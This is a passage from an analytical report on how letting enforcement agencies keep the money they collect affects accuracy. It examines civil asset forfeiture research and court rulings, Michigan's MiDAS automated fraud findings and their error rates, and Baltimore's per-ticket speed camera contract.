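When deficits grew, arrests barely changed in states with retention, but arrests of Black and Hispanic people fell in the other states. Plausibly, a budget squeeze normally reduces policing, and retention gives departments a reason to keep making the arrests that bring in money. But the finding then depends heavily on what happened during deficits in the states without retention. Only five such states are in the sample, and they make up 11% of it. If their deficits differed in some other way, such as being deeper or longer, the estimate could be wrong. On the other hand, police in those five states could still get federal money, which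 would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

Makowsky and colleagues suggest that a department looking for revenue would make the easiest arrests first, though they do not claim to have measured racial hostility. Black dealers more often sell on the street, where police can see them, while white dealers more often sell to friends indoors. People with less money and political influence are also less able to fight a seizure or complain about a patrol. A rule that never mentions race could therefore have very unequal effects. The study counts arrests and seizures but does not measure how many were mistaken.

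### Using federal law where state law is strict

If police care about the money, those in states with strict forfeiture laws should use the federal route more. *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit* (Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams, 2011) tested this in 563 police and sheriffs' departments with more than 100 officers each. It compared each department's average federal payments from 2000 to 2004 with the share of forfeiture proceeds its state let police keep, the state's standard of proof and its rule on who has to prove an owner's innocence. The Institute for Justice paid for part of the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

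Departments received more federal money where state law let them keep a smaller share of what they seized, set a higher standard of proof or made the government disprove an owner's claim of innocence. The effect of that share was the weakest of the three, significant only at the 10% level. A share 25 percentage points higher was associated with about two cents less per resident in federal payments. But where the government had to disprove innocence, a larger share was associated with more federal money, which is hard to reconcile with police simply choosing whichever route pays better.

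A later study by Holcomb and other colleagues found a larger gap. Kelly reports that an average agency in the states with the lowest rewards for police and the strongest protections for owners took in $16,756 of equitable-sharing money in 2012, compared with $8,247 in states at the other extreme. Both studies compare different states at about the same time, without data on how much the same departments seized under state law. So they are better evidence that police choose a favourable legal route than that the money makes them seize more overall.

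These results look odd next to Baicker and Jacobson's, because a department gains nothing by using the federal program if its county takes back every federal dollar. The offset may be smaller than the estimate, which was imprecise. Police chiefs may also value money they control more than money the county controls. The chief in Columbia, Missouri, called forfeiture funds "pennies from heaven" that buy things the budget will not cover, according to Makowsky and colleagues. Missouri sends forfeiture proceeds to its schools, so his department presumably got much of this money through equitable sharing.

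Kelly's two studies follow the same agencies over time, which controls for many fixed differences between places. The first covers equitable sharing nationwide from 2004 to 2014. When local unemployment rose by one percentage point, the value of the assets that police seized and later forfeited rose by about 8.5%, and the number of assets rose by about 9.5%. (Kelly calls these percentage-point increases, but they make sense only as percentages.) The second covers Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota from 2005 to 2013 and includes forfeitures under state law. In those states, a one-point rise in unemployment was associated with 11% to 12% more forfeiture activity.

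Unemployment is a rough measure of pressure on police budgets, and it may also increase crime and therefore legitimate seizures. Kelly controlled for reported serious crime, which does not include drug offences. Personal income, the other measure of local finances in the first study, did not predict forfeiture. Unemployment predicted joint operations about as strongly as adoptions, although a department short of money can start an adoption more easily. All five states in the second study let law enforcement keep most or all of the proceeds, so it had no comparison group without retention. Makowsky and colleagues did have such a group, and their similar result makes the revenue explanation more convincing.

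### Whether the seizures reduce crime

Officials defend forfeiture as a way to take away the profits and tools of crime. The Department of Justice's *Equitable Sharing Program* lists deterrence first among the program's goals. The Justice and Treasury Departments' *Guide to Equitable Sharing* (2018) describes the federal schemes as "first and foremost, law enforcement programs". Police groups add that the money pays for further policing. The National Association of Police Organizations (NAPO 2026) credits equitable sharing with helping local agencies prevent serious crime and terrorism.

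Supporters often say openly that the payment changes what police do. The head of South Carolina's sheriffs' association asked what incentive officers would have to make a special effort without it. Police Magazine reported that some local agencies considered pulling their officers out of a federal task force when the Justice Department temporarily suspended equitable-sharing payments. A police-side commentary in the magazine warned that such task forces would begin to collapse without the money. If Congress wanted more drug enforcement, the extra arrests that Baicker and Jacobson found were what it was paying for. To defend the payments, supporters still need evidence that those arrests reduced crime or drug use.

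Kelly looked for that evidence in both studies and mostly did not find it. In the national study, an extra $1,000 of equitable-sharing money per officer was associated with 2.4 more solved crimes for every 1,000 reported to city police, a difference that could easily be chance. Sheriffs' offices solved slightly more property crimes after receiving more money, a statistically significant gain of about 3.5 per 1,000. In the five-state study, extra forfeiture money was associated with fewer solved violent crimes and, more weakly, with more solved property crimes. Neither study found that the money reduced drug use.

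These results are limited evidence against the defence. In one of Kelly's main datasets, equitable sharing averaged $700 a year per officer, about 0.6% of the operating budget of $114,300 per officer. Even if a department spent that money very well, the benefit would be hard to detect in its overall record of solving crimes. Testing whether forfeiture money helps to solve burglaries also doesn't show whether the threat of forfeiture deters drug dealers. Kelly's analysis of drug use comes closer to testing deterrence, but it too looks at how much money the police received.

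New Mexico offers a more direct test. In 2015 it abolished civil forfeiture and sent the proceeds of criminal forfeiture to the state's general fund (Institute for Justice, *New Mexico Ended Civil Forfeiture*, 2024). Opponents of the change had predicted more crime. *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?* (McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter, 2024) compared nine years of monthly crime rates in New Mexico with those in control states and found that New Mexico's did not get worse. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* describes an earlier version of the analysis that used neighbouring Colorado and Texas as the controls.

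McDonald and colleagues conclude only that there was not enough evidence to say that civil forfeiture fights crime. In its own summary, the Institute goes further, saying that law enforcement remained effective. New Mexico also stopped departments from keeping what they seized at the same time as it ended civil forfeiture, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Albuquerque, the state's largest city, kept seizing cars under a local ordinance until 2018, so the reform was incomplete for much of the period.

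The newest studies have similar findings. The Institute for Justice's *Research Finds Forfeiture Does Not Reduce Crime* reports that a study of equitable sharing by Kelly and Taylor de Laveaga found no meaningful link between the money and arrest rates for violent and property crimes. It also describes a study suggesting that police are less effective where they can keep more of what they seize. The Institute is an advocate choosing which research to cite, and most of these null results come from the Institute itself or from Kelly. But supporters of forfeiture have offered little data in reply. In 2017 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the department could not properly assess its own use of forfeiture because it did not track how seizures related to criminal investigations.

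The best evidence of a benefit from revenue-driven policing comes from traffic tickets. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2011), Makowsky and Stratmann found that Massachusetts towns wrote more tickets when they were short of money, and that the extra tickets reduced accidents and injuries. So police who seek revenue can make people safer, at least when the violations that bring in money are also dangerous. That condition holds less well for cash seizures. Kelly describes a Tennessee highway task force that made ten times as many stops in the westbound lanes, where smugglers were more likely to carry money, as in the eastbound lanes, where they were more likely to carry drugs.

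### How few owners reach a judge

Nobody knows what share of forfeited property belonged to innocent people. The 2026 edition of the Institute for Justice's *Policing for Profit* reports that nearly half of forfeitures in states with usable records occur without a conviction. That figure is not an error rate, because a drug courier may abandon cash to avoid attention, and prosecutors may have a sound case for forfeiting the money but too little evidence against a person. The standard of proof is also much higher for a criminal conviction than for forfeiture.

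Judges seldom review seizures. They decided just 4% of the cases in a large Indiana sample. Hiring a lawyer for a simple case in state court costs about $3,300, while the median cash forfeiture across 24 states was $1,678, so an innocent owner would usually lose money by hiring one. Only 6% of owners who contested a forfeiture in Arizona had a lawyer, and 7% in Oregon. In the Indiana sample, more than 86% of contested cases ended in a settlement, and the owner usually got back at least half of the property's value and gave up the rest. A settlement leaves no ruling on whether the seizure was right. In Virginia, half of the successful challenges took more than nine months.

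When an owner does win, the agency generally returns the property and faces no further penalty. This is clawback alone with a low reversal rate, the combination that produces the most over-flagging in the earlier model. Some laws make the government pay a winning owner's legal fees, but the money may come from the general treasury instead of the agency's budget. Kelly adds that federal lawyers who were about to lose have returned the property and dropped the case, then argued that the owner had not really won and was owed no fees.

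### What the courts allow

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which includes a neutral judge. In four cases, American courts have decided when a financial stake breaks this rule.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people accused of breaking the Prohibition laws. He received his court fees only when he convicted, and the village kept part of the fine. He convicted Ed Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and collected $12 for himself. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the arrangement could tempt an average person, acting as judge, to forget the burden of proof. Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had given in to the temptation, and the strength of the evidence against him made no difference.

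The mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) was responsible for the village's finances and also served as judge in its traffic court, which brought in more than a third of the village's revenue and, in one year, about half. The Supreme Court held that this could tempt him to convict, even though he kept none of the money himself. The village argued that Ward, the defendant, could get a new trial in a higher court, but the Court replied that he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time.

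In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), by contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let an agency in the US Department of Labor keep child-labour penalties to cover its enforcement costs. An agency official had assessed $103,000 in penalties against a restaurant company. The official acted like a prosecutor, and a company that objected could get a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge with no stake in the result. In this case the judge had cut the penalty to $18,500. No official's salary depended on the penalties, which made up less than 1% of the agency's budget. The agency had also left more of its ordinary funding unspent than it collected in penalties, and its head office did not distribute money according to what each region brought in. The Court added that prosecutors' financial interests must have some limit, but did not say what that limit was.

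Albuquerque police seized Arlene Harjo's car after arresting her son for driving it drunk, though she had not been in it. In *Harjo v. Albuquerque* (2018), in which the Institute for Justice represented her, a federal trial judge applied *Jerrico* and ruled against the city, even though the officials running the forfeiture program were not judges. The program could spend what it raised without meaningful oversight, so in practice it set its own budget. The judge also held that the city could not make owners prove their innocence. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it came from a trial court.

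The outcomes depended mainly on who made the decision and how much their institution relied on the money. Judges are allowed almost no financial stake, even an indirect one. An agency that only brings cases may keep the proceeds if they are a small part of its income and a neutral judge is available, but the arrangement is open to challenge when the agency depends on the proceeds to exist. If a county cuts a police department's funding by the amount it seizes, the department is in much the same position as the agency in *Jerrico*, since seizing more adds nothing to its budget. Other departments are closer to Albuquerque's program. Makowsky and colleagues report that in 2012, fines and forfeitures together equalled 15% of the average police department's operating expenses, and more than 90% in 1% of departments.

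Nearly all owners in civil forfeiture cases are formally entitled to the kind of fresh hearing that mattered in *Jerrico*, but few ever get one. Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned more broadly why a country so protective of its liberties tolerates modern civil forfeiture at all, in a separate opinion in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), which Justice Clarence Thomas joined. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether a police department may fund itself from what it seizes.

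## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, mostly without anyone looking at their files. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency called the system MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. As with police forfeiture, the law set aside the proceeds for the agency that made the accusations. Michigan later reviewed nearly all of these fraud findings, so in this case there is an estimate of how many were wrong.

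### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS compared what people reported when they claimed benefits with what their employers reported. If the two differed, it sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had signed up for electronic messages and 14 if they used paper, according to *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five of the accused. Failing to answer counted as intentional fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even if the person added that any mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to assess it. It applied the agency's "logic trees" (branching if-then rules) and usually issued its findings at night.

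Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched records going back six years and posted its questions to online accounts that people had little reason to open after their benefits ended, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

The mismatch itself was often an error. Undark reports that Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency spread this over all 13 weeks of the quarter, or $723.62 a week, and concluded he had been earning while claiming benefits. Lawyers for the accused say the system also defaulted to the employer's account in any disagreement. Carmelita Colvin, a cleaner, got a bill for more than $13,000 because her employer reported that she had quit. A judge dismissed the case almost six years later, after the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two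 other workers.

Sometimes the agency had the right information but MiDAS could not use it. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation republished by Government Technology, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted records when it moved them from its 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also could not read scanned documents, so one man who faxed in his answers got a fraud finding as if he had sent nothing.

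### What one finding cost

A finding produced two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other accused the person of misleading the agency, without explaining why it thought this was deliberate. The person had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. MiDAS then sent a demand for payment and, if the person did not pay, arranged to intercept their state and federal tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

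The penalty was up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, had collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. She did not answer the questionnaire and later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. In May 2015 she received a fraud finding and a bill. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, explains that repaid benefits went back to the fund that pays benefits, while penalties and interest went into a separate account.

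| Part of Cahoo's bill | Amount | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to repay | $7,095 | Benefits fund |
| Penalty of four times the benefits | $28,380 | Penalty and interest account |
| Total | $35,475 | |

The ruling gives a total of $34,475, apparently by mistake, since the two amounts add up to $35,475. There was also interest. The Michigan Legislature's *MI HB4909*, a later bill on the same section of the law, puts it at 1% of the unpaid benefits a month, which for Cahoo would be about $71 a month.

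If the agency had attributed the overpayment to an honest mistake, the account would have received no penalty. The entire $28,380 therefore depended on whether Cahoo meant to deceive anyone, which MiDAS could not assess.

The state often collected far less than it billed. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, owed $32,748, and by July 2016 the state had taken $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages.

### How many findings were wrong

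Most accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's first review, in 2016, which covered only some of the findings that the computer had made alone. The agency later reviewed every finding that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

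| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partial review, computer only | More than 22,000 | 93% | 20,500 |
| Full review, computer only | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Full review, with an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Full review, all findings | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the first batch was part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining computer-only findings. Applying the 93% error rate to all findings therefore overstates the number of errors. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, gives that rate for more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 errors instead of 44,000. The number of people affected was smaller still, because some had more than one case.

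A similar figure, 92%, has a different origin, a February 2016 report by Michigan's auditor general. It found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included findings that judges modified, threw out or sent back to the agency.

The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives interim results for cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of reversals to averaging quarterly wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed this practice, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless an employer supplied weekly figures,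 which many were slow to do. Some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency couldn't prove it.

The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator took part. This is some evidence that people caught mistakes, but the agency did not choose cases for investigation at random, so those cases may have differed in other ways. Investigators could also apply the same logic trees and reach the same wrong answer. Some of the human involvement was slight. A staff member opened Mendyk's three cases, but the computer moved them through the decision stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings.

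Appeals corrected few of the mistakes. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, went through an appeal. Even if every one of those people had been innocent and won, appeals would have reversed only about a tenth of the wrong findings. At that reversal rate, the overseer in the earlier model profits by flagging everyone if it only has to return the money when it makes a mistake.

### Where the penalties went

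The Michigan Legislature's *2010 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2010) reserved penalties and interest for running the unemployment agency and for paying interest on federal loans to the benefits fund. Under this retention rule, the account holding this money grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

Those figures are roughly right, but they make MiDAS look more lucrative than it was. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a briefing by the Michigan House of Representatives' budget analysts, gives the account's history year by year. Michigan's fiscal year starts in October, so 2013–14 was the first year of MiDAS.

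| Fiscal year | Paid in ($ millions) | Spent ($ millions) | Balance at end of year ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2011–12 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2016–17 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |

The balance was low in 2011 because of heavy spending that year, and it had recovered to $35 million before MiDAS started. Some writers have confused the balance with annual income. Gilman (2026), for example, writes in *Code and Consequences* that penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million a year, but annual income stayed between those figures in these years.

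Still, income more than doubled in the three years after the launch. Some of the money came from employers who were late with their unemployment taxes, and Gielczyk says nobody knows how much came from wrongly accused workers. As a rough guide, the agency's 2017 review led to refunds of about $20.8 million, equal to 15% of the account's income over those three years and 36% of the increase in income over the 2012–13 level. The refunds may not have reached everyone, but they also included repaid benefits that never went into the account. On these figures, the Michigan League for Public Policy's claim that the balance grew "largely" from money wrongly taken from workers looks too strong.

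The agency used very little of the money. Until 2015 the account could pay only for the agency's administration, and the agency spent about $1.1 million of it in each of MiDAS's first two years. Legislators had authorized much more, but federal funds covered most of the costs. In 2016–17 the agency could have spent $22.7 million on administration but spent $1.2 million. Collecting more in penalties therefore did almost nothing for its budget at the time, though a reserve would be useful if federal funding fell, as Gielczyk expected.

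In 2015 legislators also allowed the account to fund the agency's parent department, including job training, and put $15.6 million into a training program for the following year. In late 2016, around the time the 93% figure came out, they moved another $10 million into the general budget to help balance it. In 2017–18, $14.5 million from the account replaced ordinary state money for job programs. The Michigan League for Public Policy objected that spending penalties this way creates a "perverse incentive" to collect as much as possible.

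### Warnings, refunds and debts that remain

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that managed the MiDAS project, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because the penalty seemed too harsh. In the earlier model, this reluctance is the personal cost of accusing an innocent person, and it was one of the few limits on false accusations. CSG also suggested removing some questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud. But the agency did not follow CSG's recommendations that an examiner review each decision the software proposed and that the questionnaire explain the accusation more clearly.

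Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had also advised against the logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director from April 2014 said she was unaware of any problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". Both accounts appear in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

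The agency could have learned about the errors from the judges who heard appeals. In April 2014, one judge threw out a finding against a landscaping worker and blamed "a glitch" in MiDAS, after the agency's own representative conceded there had been no fraud. Another judge wrote in July that MiDAS had been unable to read the facts. People who tried to complain by phone rarely got through. In one month of 2014, the agency failed to answer about 90% of more than 260,000 calls. Gilman cites a Detroit Free Press report that agency managers complained repeatedly about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who then pressured those judges. In the model, an overseer with something to lose from reversals would try to make them rarer in this way.

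The director had the automatic fraud findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The Department of Labor warned the next month that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. The agency replied that it saw no such limit in the rules, though it had already stopped making the findings automatically.

Switching off the system did not help the people it had already accused. The agency reviewed their cases only after a federal class action, pressure from the Department of Labor and a campaign by Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. It had repaid $5.4 million by late 2016 and eventually repaid $20.8 million, or about $470 for each reversed finding, far less than bills like Cahoo's. In the interim report on cases with staff involvement, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of reversals, and in many of the others it had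 not collected any of the penalty.

A 2017 law banned fraud findings based only on a computer's output. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%, according to Kohl. At the lower rate, Cahoo's bill would have been $14,190.

Getting compensation for the harm took much longer than getting the money back. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it declared its finding "null and void" and repaid him. The state argued that people in his position could not sue it for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that they could. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January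 2024.

In Cahoo's separate lawsuit, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that Geskey and the director were immune, so they did not have to pay. The court found that the four people still suing had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and that no earlier case had clearly established that these procedures were illegal. It did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional. Gilman reports that two contractors settled the case for a combined $180,000.

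In March 2020 the head of a University of Michigan legal clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people for money, and Kohl wrote in 2024 that it was still taking some people's wages. Most of these cases may come from the roughly 18,700 findings that the agency upheld in its own review. Kohl objects that the agency treats a finding as final if nobody appealed within 30 days, even when the notice went to an old address, so no judge ever considers whether it was right. Decisions from the agency's own review could also go to old addresses. When it reconsidered Mendyk's case in 2016, it mailed the new decision to an address she had left years before.

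### Whether the money caused the delay

Several facts support blaming the financial incentive. The law gave the agency a stake in the penalties. The state also badly needed money, as the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS. The agency also regularly opposed people who tried to clear their fraud debts through bankruptcy, which fits this explanation.

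But an agency intent on revenue would probably have watched its penalty income more closely. Before MiDAS, the agency had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. Auditors complained in 2017 that it was still not pursuing delinquent employers hard enough, the Associated Press (2017) reported, although employers' penalties went into the same account. A later audit found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and may have missed out on another $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The undercharging was an accident caused by badly programmed software.

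The other explanations have more direct support. When the agency adopted MiDAS, it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators, so few people remained to notice mistakes. State technology officials said they had designed the system to run "without human intervention". The agency was also under strong pressure to find more fraud because a 2011 audit had criticized it for mistakes and missed fraud that cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). It performed badly even when no fraud penalty was at stake, with judges siding with it in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud.

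The state also remained suspicious of claimants after the big penalties ended. As late as March 2020, someone who made a mistake on a claim and chose "I needed the money" as the explanation could be accused of fraud, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*.

Retention probably was not why the agency built MiDAS or kept it running, though a weak incentive may have been enough to discourage checking. Automation cut the cost of handling a flag to almost nothing, so even a small gain from each flag would make flagging everyone worthwhile, provided that the agency had to return the money only when it was caught. Even if it gained nothing from the flags, it would have had no financial reason to stop.

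The money may have mattered more to legislators, who came to rely on it for job training. But the account still held about $160 million in 2017, many times what the refunds required, so spending from it does not explain why the refunds took so long.

Kohl's title calls what happened automated "stategraft", meaning that a state illegally takes people's property to fill public coffers, whereas in ordinary graft officials take money for themselves. The term fits a system that broke federal rules and collected millions of dollars that people did not owe. But it describes where the money went, and there is much less evidence that officials acted in order to get it.

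### The same failure without a retained fund

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful comparison because the agency running it had no penalty account to fill. The scheme averaged people's annual earnings much as Michigan averaged wages over a quarter. According to *The Shakedown State* (Eubanks, 2022), nearly a million people received notices to repay money or prove they did not owe it. In 2020 the government promised to repay 381,000 debts, worth about US$525 million, and cancelled others worth US$1.25 billion.

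Michigan took about 16 months to switch off automatic fraud findings after judges first blamed MiDAS. Australia's Robodebt scheme took almost three years to stop relying solely on income averaging after the public criticism of late 2016, so a long delay can happen even when an agency doesn't keep the money it recovers. Robodebt did, however, have a savings forecast to meet, and admitting that the method was unlawful meant giving up those savings.

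An agency can also make serious mistakes when it is only trying to stop payments. Eubanks writes that California hired a private company in December 2020 to check 10 million pandemic unemployment claims. The company's software flagged 1.1 million claims, and the state stopped paying all of them without notice. At least 600,000 of them were legitimate, so at least 55% of the flags were wrong.

In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, the extra fraud monitoring was supposed to earn back its cost. As many as 30,000 parents were accused of fraud and told to repay money, Gilman writes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The parliamentary inquiry found that the savings plan kept staff from handling parents' objections, a more direct link between money and uncorrected mistakes than anyone has shown in Michigan.

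## Baltimore's speed cameras and the contractor paid per ticket

Unlike most accusations by Michigan's software, Baltimore's speed camera tickets had a human check, because Maryland law requires a police officer to approve each one. Even so, the city issued a speeding ticket to a Mazda that was stopped at a red light. The city and the contractor that screened the photos both earned money for each ticket.

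### From a radar reading to a $40 ticket

Xerox State and Local Solutions ran the cameras from autumn 2009 to the end of 2012, when there were 83 of them. If the radar measured a vehicle going at least 12 mph over the limit, the camera took two time-stamped photographs. Xerox was supposed to discard bad readings before a police officer approved the rest, according to the Baltimore Sun's *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors* (2012). The vehicle's owner then got a $40 ticket in the mail.

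According to CBS News, Xerox received $19.20 of each $40 fine that drivers paid, and the city kept the other $20.80. If a judge threw out a ticket, there was no fine to share. In the earlier model, this is clawback with no further penalty.

The total each side earned is harder to determine. *More than Half of City Speed Camera Tickets Issued to Non-City Motorists* (Baltimore Mayor's Office, 2012) reports 686,455 tickets and $19.2 million in collected revenue for fiscal 2012, about $4.2 million more than the city had projected. If all of that revenue came from $40 fines, Xerox's share would have been about $9.2 million, but the city listed only $5.46 million for running the program. When the city's inspector general later asked three departments how much the cameras had brought in overall, they answered $114 million, $107 million and $65 million.

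Maryland law already barred basing a contractor's fee on the number of tickets if the contractor "operates" the cameras. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Montgomery County paid its contractor $16.25 a ticket and argued that the county was the operator. In February 2013, a judge in Baltimore County, which borders the city, ruled that Xerox's per-ticket fees there were illegal. The ruling did not bind other judges, according to HuffPost.

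### How many tickets were wrong

Throughout 2012, Baltimore officials said that less than a quarter of 1% of the tickets were wrong. Sun reporters checked some of them by using road markings to measure how far a vehicle had moved between the two photographs. NBC Chicago's *Xerox Issued 1,000s of Bogus Speeding Tickets in Baltimore* describes a check in which the ticketed truck had moved no more than 30 feet in the half second between photographs, so its speed was at most 41 mph. At 70 mph, it would have travelled about 51 feet. The reporters found false readings at seven cameras. Emails showed that the city and Xerox had both known of problems with the camera that photographed the truck since early February, before it produced most of the false readings that the Sun documented from it.

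That December, weeks before its contract ended, Xerox disclosed an error rate of 5.2% at five cameras and switched them off. It blamed high-sided trucks for distorting the radar readings. The five cameras had issued at least 15,000 tickets, so that rate implies about 780 were wrong. The city's transportation director said about 350 would be voided or refunded.

The city then hired URS, an engineering consultancy, to check Xerox's work. URS took the first 26 tickets after May 15, 2012 at each of 37 cameras and compared the recorded speeds with the distances between photographs, according to *Maryland*, an article on TheNewspaper.com, which is critical of traffic cameras.

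| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Share of tickets that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| City officials | All 83 cameras | Under 0.25% |
| Xerox | Five cameras it switched off | 5.2% |
| Xerox | The remaining cameras | Under 0.5% |
| URS | 933 tickets from 37 cameras | 10.6%, plus 25.6% questionable |

URS could confirm only about 64% of the tickets as valid. The photographs often showed several vehicles, and in many cases the ticket had gone to the wrong one. Twelve cameras had no errors in the sample, while 13 had error rates of at least 10%. The error rate was 45% for a camera on Eastern Avenue and 58% for one on Loch Raven Boulevard. But the sample included only about 26 tickets from each camera, so a result of 58% is consistent with a true error rate of about 39% to 74%.

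Broadwater and Calvert (2014) calculated in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* that a 10% error rate on roughly 700,000 tickets a year would mean 70,000 wrong tickets and $2.8 million in fines. If every driver paid, Xerox's share of those fines would have been about $1.3 million.

This estimate is rough because URS checked fewer than half the cameras and took about the same number of tickets from each, however busy it was. A camera that misreads speeds probably issues extra tickets, so faulty cameras may have accounted for a larger share of the city's tickets than of the sample. If all the questionable tickets were wrong too, the total would be closer to 250,000.

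### Nine seconds a ticket

Xerox and its successor, Brekford, sent the police about 2,500 tickets a day. In December 2014, the inspector general found that two officers spent about three hours a day on them, or roughly nine seconds per ticket. *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*, also from TheNewspaper.com, quotes the report as calling this "an inadequate amount of time". Nine seconds is too short to measure how far a truck moved between two photographs. The officers also missed errors that required no measurement, such as the ticket for the stationary Mazda.

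Burns (2015), in *Report Finds Incompetence Doomed City Speed Camera Program*, reports that a city council inquiry found much the same pace, six to nine seconds a ticket, and learned that the officers were working overtime after shifts of eight to ten hours. Their overtime did not depend on how many tickets they approved. Baltimore therefore had the split between contractor and salaried reviewer that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports, but the reviewers had almost no time to check each ticket.

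The city could have afforded to spend more time reviewing tickets. Spending a full minute on each one would have taken about 42 hours of police time a day instead of six, and the city's share of a day's tickets came to as much as $52,000 if every driver paid. But each ticket an officer rejected would have cost the city up to $20.80, so the city had some of the same incentive as its contractor not to look too closely.

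The inspector general wrote that paying per ticket "creates an opportunity for abuse", but did not find that Xerox had approved bad tickets to earn more. The investigators had little chance to establish whether it had, because Xerox gave only cursory answers, Brekford refused to cooperate and the police declined interviews.

The council inquiry mainly blamed inexperience and understaffing. One transportation employee spent three months asking to return to his regular job because he did not know how to do this one. His supervisor replied that there was nobody better to send.

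Money may still explain some of the understaffing. The council's report also said the city had developed "an increasingly serious dependence" on camera income, according to *Baltimore, Maryland Looks To Revive Traffic Cameras*. Brekford took over in January 2013 and could not get Xerox's equipment to work properly. Word soon came down that the city was "losing a million dollars a month", and Brekford issued some tickets with no time stamps. Officials discussed a bonus that Brekford could earn even if it issued up to 250 wrong tickets a month.

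### The audit the city withheld

The city received URS's findings in April 2013 and within a week shut down the cameras, which Brekford was then running. But it did not disclose the error rate and refused council members' requests to release the audit. The public learned the figures only when the Sun obtained them in January 2014.

The city's chief lawyer said that releasing the audit would violate a settlement with Xerox, in which the city paid the company $2.3 million for invoices from late 2012 and agreed to keep related documents confidential. He also called the audit "a critical part of the settlement negotiations". The city had therefore used evidence of wrong tickets to settle its own dispute with Xerox without telling the drivers who had paid those tickets.

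In the Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), a spokesman called URS's audit "inconclusive" and said the city had already voided erroneous tickets and provided refunds. The mayor said that URS was "not sufficiently qualified to do a complete review" and that she trusted Xerox's review of itself more. But Baltimore Fishbowl's *You May Go Cross-Eyed Trying to Figure This One Out* reported that the city had just rehired URS to monitor the cameras, and that officials said its audit had led to no refunds.

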